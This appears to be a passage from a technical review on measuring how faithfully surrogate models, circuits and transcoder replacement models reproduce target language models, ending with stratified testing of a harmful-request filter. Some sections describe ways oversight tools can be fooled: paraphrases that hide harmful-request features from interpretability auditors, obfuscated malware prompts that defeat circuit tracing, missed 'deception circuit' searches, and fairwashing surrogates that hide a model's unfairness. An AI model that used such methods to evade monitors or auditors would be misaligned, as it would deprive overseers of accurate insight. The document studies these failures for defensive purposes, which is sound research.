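When used to validate surrogates, CAPA can score a perfect copy of the target lower than a less faithful surrogate. In the same example, a perfect copy of model 1 would have an observed agreement with it of only 0.75, because two random picks from identical probabilities often differ. Its CAPA would be about 0.49. A surrogate that chose A both times with complete certainty would have a CAPA of 0.70, although its probabilities are further from model 1's.

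Goel and colleagues acknowledge that CAPA approaches 1 only when models are certain of their answers, and they don't consider this a problem for comparing language models in general. Someone validating a surrogate should at least calculate the target's CAPA with itself as a reference point, and directly measure how much the surrogate's probabilities differ from the target's.

The assumption about wrong options can also inflate CAPA. Test writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer. Two models that both choose it will agree more often than CAPA's baseline rate, even if they have little else in common.

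CAPA doesn't require probabilities. Researchers can assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the rest, and with two options the result is then identical to error consistency. CAPA is harder to apply to free text. Goel and colleagues suggest a version for short answers compared by exact match, but their experiments used only multiple-choice questions.

### Model judges and shared mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models give higher marks to models similar to themselves. They asked 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

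The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, at 51% versus 41%.

Part of the correlation arises because better models both deserve higher marks and resemble capable judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was still statistically significant for each. They compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation may be that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given too.

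A language model used to judge whether a surrogate's free-text answers are as good as the target's may miss mistakes that it shares with the surrogate. It would be safer to ask the model only whether the two answers have the same meaning, and to check a sample by hand.

Similarity can also limit what one model learns from another. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned large models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The large models improved more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the smaller models' errors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Controlling for the difference in accuracy reduced this to −0.35, so differences in accuracy seem to explain much of the original correlation.

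Among 130 language models from a public leaderboard, the more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, two capable models chosen at random will share many mistakes, so a positive error consistency or CAPA will be even weaker evidence that a surrogate reproduces anything specific to its target.

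### Matching the statistic to the question

The right statistic depends on what someone wants to learn from the surrogate.

| Question about the surrogate | Statistic | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it give the target's output? | Raw agreement | No |
| How many of the target's flags does it repeat, and how many of its own are extra? | Positive agreement in each direction | No |
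| Do its labels match the target's more often than the label frequencies explain? | Cohen's kappa | No |
| Does it flag the wrong number of inputs, or the wrong inputs? | Quantity and allocation disagreement | No |
| Is it wrong on the same inputs more often than the two accuracies explain? | Error consistency | Yes |
| Does it also choose the same wrong answers? | CAPA | Yes |

Prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1 aren't in the table because they add almost no information beyond raw agreement when flags are rare. When both labels are common, AC1 is usually close to kappa.

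A surrogate can be good for predicting the target's output but almost useless for finding its mistakes. If two models are each 99% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on about 98% of inputs, but their error consistency is 0. In 1,000 inputs, each model makes about 10 errors, but both err on the same input only 0.1 times on average.

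## How closely do circuits and replacement models follow the target on single prompts?

Researchers usually check how closely circuits and replacement models follow the target by averaging a score over many prompts, and a good average can hide large errors on individual ones. One might still expect these surrogates to follow the target more closely than an extracted tree or a distilled student does, because they consist largely of the target's own components.

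### Testing a circuit by ablation

Most language models are transformers, networks with two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. Researchers represent a transformer as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of this graph.

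Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. They overwrite the other components' outputs with values that carry no information specific to the prompt, then check whether the model can still do the task.

The most studied example comes from GPT-2, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task that they identified by hand.

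The result of the test depends on what replaces the ablated outputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe three common choices:

- Zero ablation uses zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of similar prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on one other prompt, such as a sentence with three different names.

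Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between prompts. The correct next word in every prompt in this task is a name, so the ablated components can still indicate that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Under zero ablation, the circuit also has to determine that the next word is a name. The same circuit can therefore pass with one method and fail with another. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

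The usual score for this task compares logits, the numbers that a model assigns to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The score is the share of this difference that the circuit recovers:

recovered share = circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference × 100%

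A score of 100% means that the circuit favors the right name by exactly the same margin as the full model does. Above 100%, the circuit's margin is larger. If the full model favors the right name, a negative score means that the circuit favors the wrong one.

### How averages cancel errors

Suppose a circuit has these results on three prompts.

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered share |
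|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 250% |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −50% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The average is perfect, but the circuit matches the model on only one prompt. On prompt 2, the full model assigns the right name about 55 times the probability of the wrong one, while the circuit assigns the wrong name about seven times the probability of the right one.

Researchers can average the share recovered on each prompt (an average of ratios) or divide the circuit's average logit difference by the model's (a ratio of averages). The two results are equal here because the model's logit difference is the same on every prompt, but they can differ widely when it varies.

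| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% |

The average of ratios is 420%, and the ratio of averages is 93%. The circuit's error is only slightly larger on the third prompt (1.0) than on each of the first two (0.8), but dividing by 0.1 makes the third prompt's score large enough to dominate the average of ratios.

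The ratio of averages is more stable because it gives more weight to prompts where the model has a strong preference, but errors on different prompts can still cancel. The ratio would be 80% without the third prompt, where an overshoot makes the circuit look better.

Researchers can prevent cancellation by taking the absolute or squared gap on each prompt before averaging. In the first table, the average gap is 0, but the average absolute gap is 4, as large as the model's own logit difference. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used squared gaps in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

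### The indirect-object circuit, prompt by prompt

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. They used mean ablation and a ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method, and the score moved a lot:

- Ablating individual edges instead of whole components raised it substantially. With edges and positions specified as in the original circuit, the median was well above 100%.
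- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ignoring the circuit's specified word positions, and ablating at every position instead, also lowered the score.
- An average of ratios was much higher than a ratio of averages.
- Using more prompts to calculate the mean for mean ablation raised the score steadily.

The score was also consistently higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for") than when the answer came first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for").

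Scores on individual prompts varied much more. The middle half of the scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many single prompts. They recommend that researchers report the worst case as well as the average, since a circuit with highly variable scores may have a good average because very high and very low scores cancel out.

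They found similar variation in a circuit that completes the documentation of computer functions. A third circuit, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, scored 0% under resample ablation, compared with 33% for guessing. The substituted outputs came from prompts about athletes in other sports, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers who found that circuit were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for everything required to answer, so the score doesn't refute their claim, but it does show how much the ablation method can affect the result.

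### Is the variation only a matter of division?

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that most of the variation between prompts is harmless. In their main example, subject-verb agreement, they changed a prompt such as "The books on the table" to "The book on the table" and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted from plural to singular verbs. A circuit's faithfulness is its shift divided by the full model's, and its unfaithfulness is how far that ratio is from 1.

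Scores still varied greatly across prompts when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each one. Most prompts in one template had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20, which means the circuit's error in reproducing the model's shift was about 20 times as large as the shift itself. This ruled out averaging as the main cause of the variation. Researchers usually choose a circuit's edges by averaging over many prompts, which can make the circuit suit some prompts better than others.

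They then measured the gap between the circuit's shift and the model's without dividing. Extreme unfaithfulness usually occurred where the model's shift was close to zero. On those prompts the undivided gap tended to be smaller than elsewhere, so the circuits were not failing badly. The division had magnified small errors, as on the third prompt of the second table.

Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on three tasks, including the indirect-object task, with two small models and circuits of many sizes. The pattern mostly held, although many correlations were not statistically significant. When they checked the plain gap, they excluded the prompts with the largest shifts because, on one task, the gap shrank again on those prompts.

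#### What survives of each claim

Wu and colleagues are almost certainly right about the most extreme scores. If GPT-2's logit difference on a prompt were 4, the circuit's would have to be 400 to give a recovered share of 10,000%. It's far more likely that GPT-2 had almost no preference between the names.

But a few extreme scores barely affect the middle half of the distribution, and Miller and colleagues found a wide spread there too. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 4, 50 percentage points is a gap of 2 logits, enough to change the odds between the two names about sevenfold. Moderately small denominators may explain part of this spread. Wu and colleagues also tested circuits found by an algorithm and used a somewhat different score, so their results don't show how much of the spread in Wang's circuit comes from division.

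Small denominators are not always harmless. In the score that Miller and colleagues used, a small denominator means that the model barely prefers one name, so a small error can change the answer. If the model's logit difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is −0.9, the gap is only 1.0, but they choose different names, so the circuit can't explain the model's choice on that prompt.

Wu and colleagues' explanation suggests that arithmetic is not the only cause. When a prompt produces a stronger effect, the most important edges contribute much more, while the minor edges contribute about as much as before. On prompts with weak effects, the edges outside the circuit therefore account for a larger share of the total, so the circuit leaves out proportionally more of what the model does, even though the amount is small in absolute terms.

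They also found that a good score on one prompt can be a coincidence, because a small circuit can happen to give the right value for that prompt. On the worst prompt in their main example, a circuit of just 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27. Adding more edges raised it to about 80 at one point, even though a larger circuit should resemble the model more closely overall.

So the recovered share is a poor measure for single prompts, and the plain gap is better. Neither directly measures how often the circuit and the model prefer the same name. Per-example agreement would measure this without any division, and researchers could report it alongside the plain gap.

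#### A test that compares wins and losses

Shi and colleagues proposed a different test, which uses paired results but ignores the size of the differences. They count the prompts on which the circuit does better than the full model. If the two are equivalent, each should do better on about half the prompts, and the test allows a margin of ten percentage points either way.

Two circuits that researchers had built into small models passed the test. All four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, including the indirect-object circuit, failed, which means that in each case either the circuit or the full model did better on clearly more than half of the prompts.

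The test doesn't measure how large the differences are. A circuit that is always worse by a trivial amount would fail, while one that is far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

The discovered circuits were still much better than random ones. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's edges with little effect on its faithfulness.

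### Circuits that work for only some prompts

A circuit's average score also depends on the mix of prompts, because a model may use different components for different wordings. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts written in many templates. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group shared many.

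In one case, a circuit from one prompt was applied to a prompt from another template. The full model gave one verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the other, and the prompt's own circuit favored the same form by 0.07. The circuit from the other prompt favored the opposite form by 0.22, so it would have been misleading as an explanation of the model's output.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested such transfers more systematically. They wrote several variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tried each circuit on other variants of the same task. Their faithfulness score resembles the recovered share, but they first subtract the result for a fully ablated model, so a circuit scores 0 if it does no better than that model and 1 if it matches the full model.

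| Result | Pairs of variants |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 |
| Only one transferred | 86 |
| Neither transferred | 7 |

In one task, a model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and names the object in a given box. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing it only on questions about the first object would not reveal this drop.

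A test set that includes every kind of prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of arithmetic problems and box questions and found a single circuit for the mixture in a Llama model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

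The mixed circuit looks excellent on both tasks, but 98% of its edges also appear in at least one of the two separate circuits. It seems to be largely a combination of the two, and much of it may be irrelevant to any one prompt. Researchers therefore need to report scores for each template separately and check whether a smaller circuit works equally well for each.

However, two circuits that share few edges don't necessarily behave differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the prompt, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits had noticeably different edges but usually worked on each other's prompts. Even repeated extractions with equally common words gave different edges. Transfer tests are therefore more informative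 than counts of shared edges, though they don't settle whether circuits that give the same outputs also work in the same way.

Makou and colleagues also found that, in the four larger models, two circuits either both got an example right or both got it wrong 78% to 93% of the time. Circuits from different word frequencies agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same frequency, which supports the claim that word frequency made little difference.

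Much of this agreement would be expected from the circuits' accuracy alone. Average circuit accuracy in these models ranged from 88% to 96%, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples if their errors were independent. This rough calculation from averages suggests that two circuits from the same model mostly fail on different examples. The full models were right on at least 93% of examples, so the circuits probably fail on many examples that the model gets right, and neither circuit would reliably predict the model's own mistakes.

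### Which connections count as part of the circuit

The score can also depend on how strictly researchers define the outside of a circuit. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from component A to component B, but not the one from A to C. In an edge-level test, researchers ablate the connection from A to C. In what Makou and colleagues call a source-level test, researchers keep it because A belongs to the circuit. Makou and colleagues say that most studies test circuits at this looser level.

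Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in the circuits for every word frequency and tested this shared core at both edge level and source level. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the core was about 12% accurate at edge level and 97% accurate at source level, so most of its apparent success came from connections that the algorithm had not selected. In the smallest model, the looser source-level test added 22 percentage points.

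A stricter test can give a higher score. The indirect-object circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues removed connections between components instead of the components themselves, even though this stricter test removes more of the model. Some of the removed connections may reduce the preference for the correct name, so removing them would strengthen it. The higher score doesn't make the circuit more faithful, because a recovered share above 100% is also a mismatch with the full model.

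Accuracy also doesn't measure how closely a circuit matches the model's probabilities. Makou and colleagues measured this with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 only if the circuit and the model assign the same probability to every possible next word. Their circuits had values between 0.21 and 0.71. This means that, for words sampled from the model, the circuits assigned a geometric mean of about 81% to 49% of the probability the model did. So even circuits whose top prediction is usually right can differ considerably from the model in the probabilities they assign.

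This divergence compares outputs on each prompt and can't be negative, so errors don't cancel across prompts. But Wu and colleagues found that computers sometimes round tiny probabilities to exactly zero, which can make the divergence infinite.

### Replacement models built from transcoders

Replacement models usually substitute a transcoder for an MLP. Researchers train the transcoder to produce the MLP's output from the same input. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at any time.

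*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) builds replacement models for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoders are trained to match the MLPs' outputs, with a penalty for having many active features.

#### The full replacement model

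A replacement model can give a different output from the original model even when its transcoders have low reconstruction error. During training, each transcoder receives its inputs from the original model, so an error in one layer doesn't affect what the next layer receives. In the full replacement model, transcoders replace all the MLPs at once, so later layers receive inputs that already contain errors. The transcoders weren't trained on inputs with these errors, and the errors can grow from layer to layer.

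Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely a replacement model follows the original by comparing the token (a word or part of a word) that each model rated most likely to come next. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the full replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

The test prompts came from varied text like that used to train language models, but Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. They wanted to exclude easy tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase. The figure is therefore a limited guide to agreement on ordinary text, which would probably be higher. For example, if half the tokens in a text were easy and the replacement model matched the original on 98% of those and 50% of the rest, it would match on 74%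 overall.

The original model was right on every prompt in the test, so the replacement's 50% agreement with it is also the replacement's accuracy on these prompts. The test therefore can't show whether the replacement repeats any of the original's mistakes. Using the replacement to study those mistakes would require a separate test on tokens that the original gets wrong.

#### The local replacement model

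Because the full replacement model is so often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a corrected version, which they build for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add these differences back as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from that run.

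The result is a local replacement model, which gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so 100% agreement is no evidence that the transcoder is any good. If a transcoder always produced zeros, the error terms would contain the whole output of every MLP, and the local replacement would still match perfectly.

Measuring how much of the output depends on the error terms is more useful. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a replacement score, roughly the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back through features to the words of the prompt. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for a set of separate transcoders, one for each layer, even though both local replacement models would have matched the original's output exactly.

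On some prompts, error terms dominate the replacement model. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues asked it for malware using scrambled spelling and capitalization. At the scrambled words, almost all the active parts of the replacement model were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Attempts to trick a model often look unusual, so a replacement that works well on ordinary text may fail on the prompts that matter most for safety.

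A local replacement matches the original model exactly on the original prompt, so researchers have to change something to test whether the two respond in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues altered the internal activity of both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the differences grew substantially over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

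#### Why a later figure is so much higher

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts from earlier conversations. They report that the replacement for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) had the same top prediction as the original 98.7% of the time.

The difference between 50% and 98.7% agreement probably has more to do with the models and the test conditions than with better transcoders. Mao and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, a design that matched the original model less often than cross-layer transcoders did in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also removed the easy tokens, while the memory prompts stop partway through a fixed format, where few continuations make sense. At one stage, the model only has to choose between adding, updating, deleting and doing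 nothing. High agreement is much easier to reach on tokens like these than on the uncertain ones in Anthropic's test.

Adding error terms can also raise agreement to 100%. To compare two replacement models fairly, researchers would need to run both without error terms on the same kinds of text, and report agreement separately for easy tokens, hard tokens and tokens that the original model gets wrong.

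Even 98.7% agreement didn't guarantee a useful explanation. Mao and colleagues looked for the features that the smallest model used to extract facts from a conversation, and switched off the ten that recurred most often. This changed the probability of the model's answer by only 0.004 more than switching off random features did, which could easily be chance. For the features involved in deciding what to do with a stored fact, the difference was 0.259. The model may extract facts with many weak features or with its attention heads, which the transcoders don't replace.

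## On which inputs should agreement be tested, and what do the disagreements reveal?

An agreement rate applies only to the kinds of inputs tested. Most test sets contain mainly common, easy inputs, on which almost any competent surrogate will match its target. People who oversee a model often care more about rare inputs, such as harmful requests or attempts to trick the model. A surrogate can disagree with its target on a large share of those and still match it on 98% of ordinary traffic.

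### Surrogates that fail on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of brackets, such as "([])", to predict which bracket closes next. The training strings used 20 types of bracket and nested them at most 10 deep. Some test strings reused patterns of opening and closing brackets from training, but with different bracket types. Others had new patterns or deeper nesting.

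The researchers then simplified the attention head that finds the matching bracket. One surrogate compressed the vectors that the head compares, keeping only the few directions in which they varied most on training strings. Another left those vectors unchanged but made the head attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, whereas the target also gives some attention to others.

| Test strings | Target's accuracy | Compressed surrogate | Single-bracket surrogate |
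|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 100% | Almost always matches the target | Matches closely |
| New patterns | Nearly 100% | Often differs, and is less accurate | Matches closely |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Often differs, and is less accurate | Differs, and is slightly more accurate |

The compressed surrogate needed only four dimensions to give nearly the same predictions as the target on familiar patterns. Someone who relied on it would have expected the target to fail on new patterns, but the target handled them almost perfectly. The single-bracket surrogate passed the test on new patterns and failed only on deeper nesting, where it made the target look better than it was.

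The compressed vectors mostly recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even and lost finer detail that the target needed for harder strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied strings might help. But a feature can matter a lot on new inputs while accounting for little of the overall variation, and a surrogate with a high R² can miss important features for the same reason.

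A follow-up used larger transformers, trained to predict the next character of Java functions, and compressed one attention head at a time. The surrogates matched their targets less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement did not clearly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. So it's hard to predict which kinds of unfamiliar input will make a surrogate disagree with its target.

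The drop also depended on what the target was predicting, and was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Compressing one head, which seems to copy earlier words, reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unseen languages. These figures cover only characters that the target predicted correctly, and agreement was lower on the characters it got wrong.

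Separately trained models can diverge even more. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. Every string in the training data either nested properly or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get them all right by checking the nesting or just by counting.

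All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so any two of them agreed on at least 98%. Li and colleagues then tested strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket in an invalid order. Models that had learned to count brackets accepted nearly all of these strings, while models that had learned to check nesting rejected nearly all of them. A counting model used as a surrogate for a nesting model would therefore agree with it on at least 98% of familiar strings but on almost none of these.

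Testing on more familiar strings, however many, would not have revealed this. A good test set therefore needs inputs on which the plausible rules give different answers. Attention patterns can help researchers choose these inputs, since the patterns on familiar strings usually predicted which rule a model would follow on the new ones.

### Evidence from larger models

More recent studies of larger models suggest that the problem persists, but they mostly measure internal features rather than whether the surrogate gives the target's output. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity using a small number of active features and then reconstruct the activity from them. Adding typos to general-knowledge test questions made the autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B activate more features. In a much smaller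 model trained on text without typos, putting one in every word increased the number of active features by nearly 30%. Reconstruction errors were also often larger for unusual inputs.

The target model, Llama, also became less accurate, falling from 66.7% to 51.0% when only 5% of words had typos. The extra features may therefore reflect a real disruption in the target's processing, and Suresh and colleagues use them to detect inputs that are unusual for the model. This could help in choosing test inputs for a surrogate, but it doesn't show how often the surrogate and target would disagree on them.

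Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested paraphrases in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Using sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of open models, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a change in wording. When they replaced one word with a synonym, roughly 8 to 16 of the 20 features remained in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, only about 2 to 11 remained. In one example, features about growing a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have approved a dangerous request.

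But the underlying model also predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word changes, so some of its features should have changed too. A fairer test of fidelity would include a separate analysis of paraphrases that leave the target's output the same, though the target might still reach that output in a different way.

These results matter most when researchers don't find what they were looking for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, considers a team that searches a replacement model for a "deception circuit" without success. The team can conclude only that it didn't find one in the replacement. If nobody has tested whether the replacement agrees with the target on the kinds of prompt where the target might deceive, the negative result is very weak evidence about the target.

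### Differences between groups of people

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured whether surrogates follow their targets equally well for different groups of people. They fitted four kinds of surrogate to models that predicted income, bar exam results, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. Overall fidelity was above 85%, but it was sometimes much lower for one group.

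The largest shortfall was for LIME, the local linear method, applied to a neural network that predicted bar exam results, where agreement for one racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. The shortfall was also large for two surrogates that covered all inputs, at 13.5 points for an additive model and 11.5 for a decision tree. But in the intensive-care and reoffending data, no group was more than about 1.2 points below average when the surrogates could use all the features. Using fewer features makes a surrogate easier to read, but it often widened the gaps.

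The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. For LIME and the neural network that predicted income, agreement for one sex was 6.9 points below average and 20.6 points below agreement for the other, which implies that the group with lower agreement made up about two-thirds of the people. Testers therefore need to check every group. Balagopalan and colleagues tried training methods that give more weight to difficult cases or smaller groups, which narrowed some gaps but left others.

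#### When equal agreement hides unfairness

A surrogate can agree with its target equally often in every group and still fail to show that the target is unfair. Suppose a bank's model approves 50% of men and 30% of women. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it rejects some men the model approves, equal to 5% of all men, and approves some women the model rejects, equal to 5% of all women. The surrogate agrees with the model on 95% of each group, but it approves 45% of men and 35% of women, which halves the gap from 20 percentage points to 10.

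| | Men approved | Women approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Surrogate | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

The surrogate agrees with the target on 95% of men and 95% of women, yet it shows only half the gap in approval rates. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate changes the gap in approval rates between two groups by the difference between its average errors for those groups, counting wrongful approvals as positive and wrongful rejections as negative. Here the average errors are −5 points for men and +5 for women. Agreement is the same for both groups because it doesn't depend on the sign of the errors.

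Someone could build such a surrogate deliberately. *Fairwashing* (2019) gives that name to explaining an unfair model with a high-fidelity surrogate that is significantly less unfair. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested how easy this is by training surrogates to match a target as closely as possible while keeping their own unfairness below a limit. They found logistic regression surrogates less than half as unfair as their targets on all four datasets they tried.

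| Dataset | Surrogate's agreement with the target | Difference between groups in the target's positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Above 92% | 16–17 points |
| Bank marketing | Above 96% | 9–10 points |
| Reoffending | Above 81% | 24–28 points |
| Credit default | Above 90% | 2–3 points |

The credit result is less impressive than it looks, because the target was barely unfair by this measure and there was little unfairness to hide. The income result is more worrying, because many auditors would accept a surrogate with 92% agreement, and this one could hide more than half of a 16-point difference. Testing on new people may not help, because the surrogates stayed about as faithful on people they had not been tailored to.

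A surrogate can also contain evidence of unfairness that is hard to find. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, considered a target that never gives one group a positive decision. They showed that the target's operator could push the split on group membership as far down the surrogate decision tree as the operator wanted, where a reader might never notice it. They had expected a tree fitted to this target to have that split near the top.

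An auditor who can query the target should compare the groups' approval rates without using the surrogate. If only the company can query the target, the auditor should at least choose the test inputs and ask for disagreements in each direction. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that an imperfect surrogate will always have some differences, and that no detection method eliminates the problem in general.

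### How to choose the test inputs

Testers can avoid much of this by dividing inputs into strata, or subsets, before they compare the models. For a filter that refuses harmful requests, five kinds of input deserve attention:

- **Rare harmful inputs.** People or a separate model should identify these. If testers use the target's own refusals, they will leave out every harmful request that it misses.
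- **Inputs near the decision threshold.** A small numerical error in the surrogate is enough to change the decision here.
- **Shifted inputs.** These are in languages, formats or subject areas that were rare in the data used to build the surrogate.
- **Adversarial inputs.** Someone has written these to trick the target or to make the two models disagree.
- **High-cost inputs.** A single mistake on one of these would do great harm, so they may need testing even if almost nobody sends them.

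Testers should define the strata before they see any disagreements. Otherwise they can search through many subsets and report only those that support their case. They also need a rule for inputs that fit more than one stratum, such as assigning each to the first that applies, so that the combined figure doesn't count any input twice.

Next, they randomly sample each stratum, including far more of the rare inputs than ordinary traffic would contain. They report agreement for each stratum. To estimate overall agreement, they multiply each stratum's agreement by its share of real traffic and add the results.

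#### A worked example

Suppose the filter receives a million requests a month. Testers run the target and the surrogate on 400 requests from each of four strata.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Requests tested | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.5% | 400 | 160 | 60% |
| Near the threshold | 3% | 400 | 80 | 80% |
| Unfamiliar language or format | 1.5% | 400 | 60 | 85% |
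| Everything else | 95% | 400 | 4 | 99% |

overall agreement = (0.005 × 60%) + (0.03 × 80%) + (0.015 × 85%) + (0.95 × 99%) ≈ 98.0%

The surrogate agrees with the target on 98% of traffic but only 60% of harmful requests. Unweighted agreement over the 1,600 tested requests would be 81%, which is not the rate for ordinary traffic or for any single stratum.

A simple random sample of 1,600 requests would contain only about eight harmful ones. If the models agreed on five of those, the 95% confidence interval for agreement on harmful requests would run from about 31% to 86%. With 400 harmful requests, it would run from about 55% to 65%. The overall agreement estimate would be slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.7, because the testers would test fewer ordinary requests.

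The usual rules for dividing a sample among strata aim to make the overall estimate precise. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) compares two such rules for estimating a model's accuracy. Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of traffic, while Neyman allocation multiplies that share by how much results vary within the stratum. Such methods can make the overall estimate more precise, by a factor of up to ten on one image dataset. But Neyman allocation would assign only about 34 of the 1,600 queries here to harmful requests, leaving a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way for that stratum. If oversight depends on a stratum, testers should base its sample size on how precisely they need to know its result.

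Results by stratum can also be reweighted when traffic changes. If harmful requests rose to 5% of traffic and ordinary ones fell to 90.5%, overall agreement would be about 96.3%, provided agreement within each stratum stayed the same.

Adversarial inputs don't belong in the weighted agreement figure because they have no stable share of traffic, since attackers can send more of whatever works. Testers should separately report the lowest agreement they could produce and how hard they tried. As Ladner and Althoff point out about their own attacks, a successful attack shows that a measure can fall at least that far, but doesn't rule out an attack that lowers it further.

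#### Strata still need paired results

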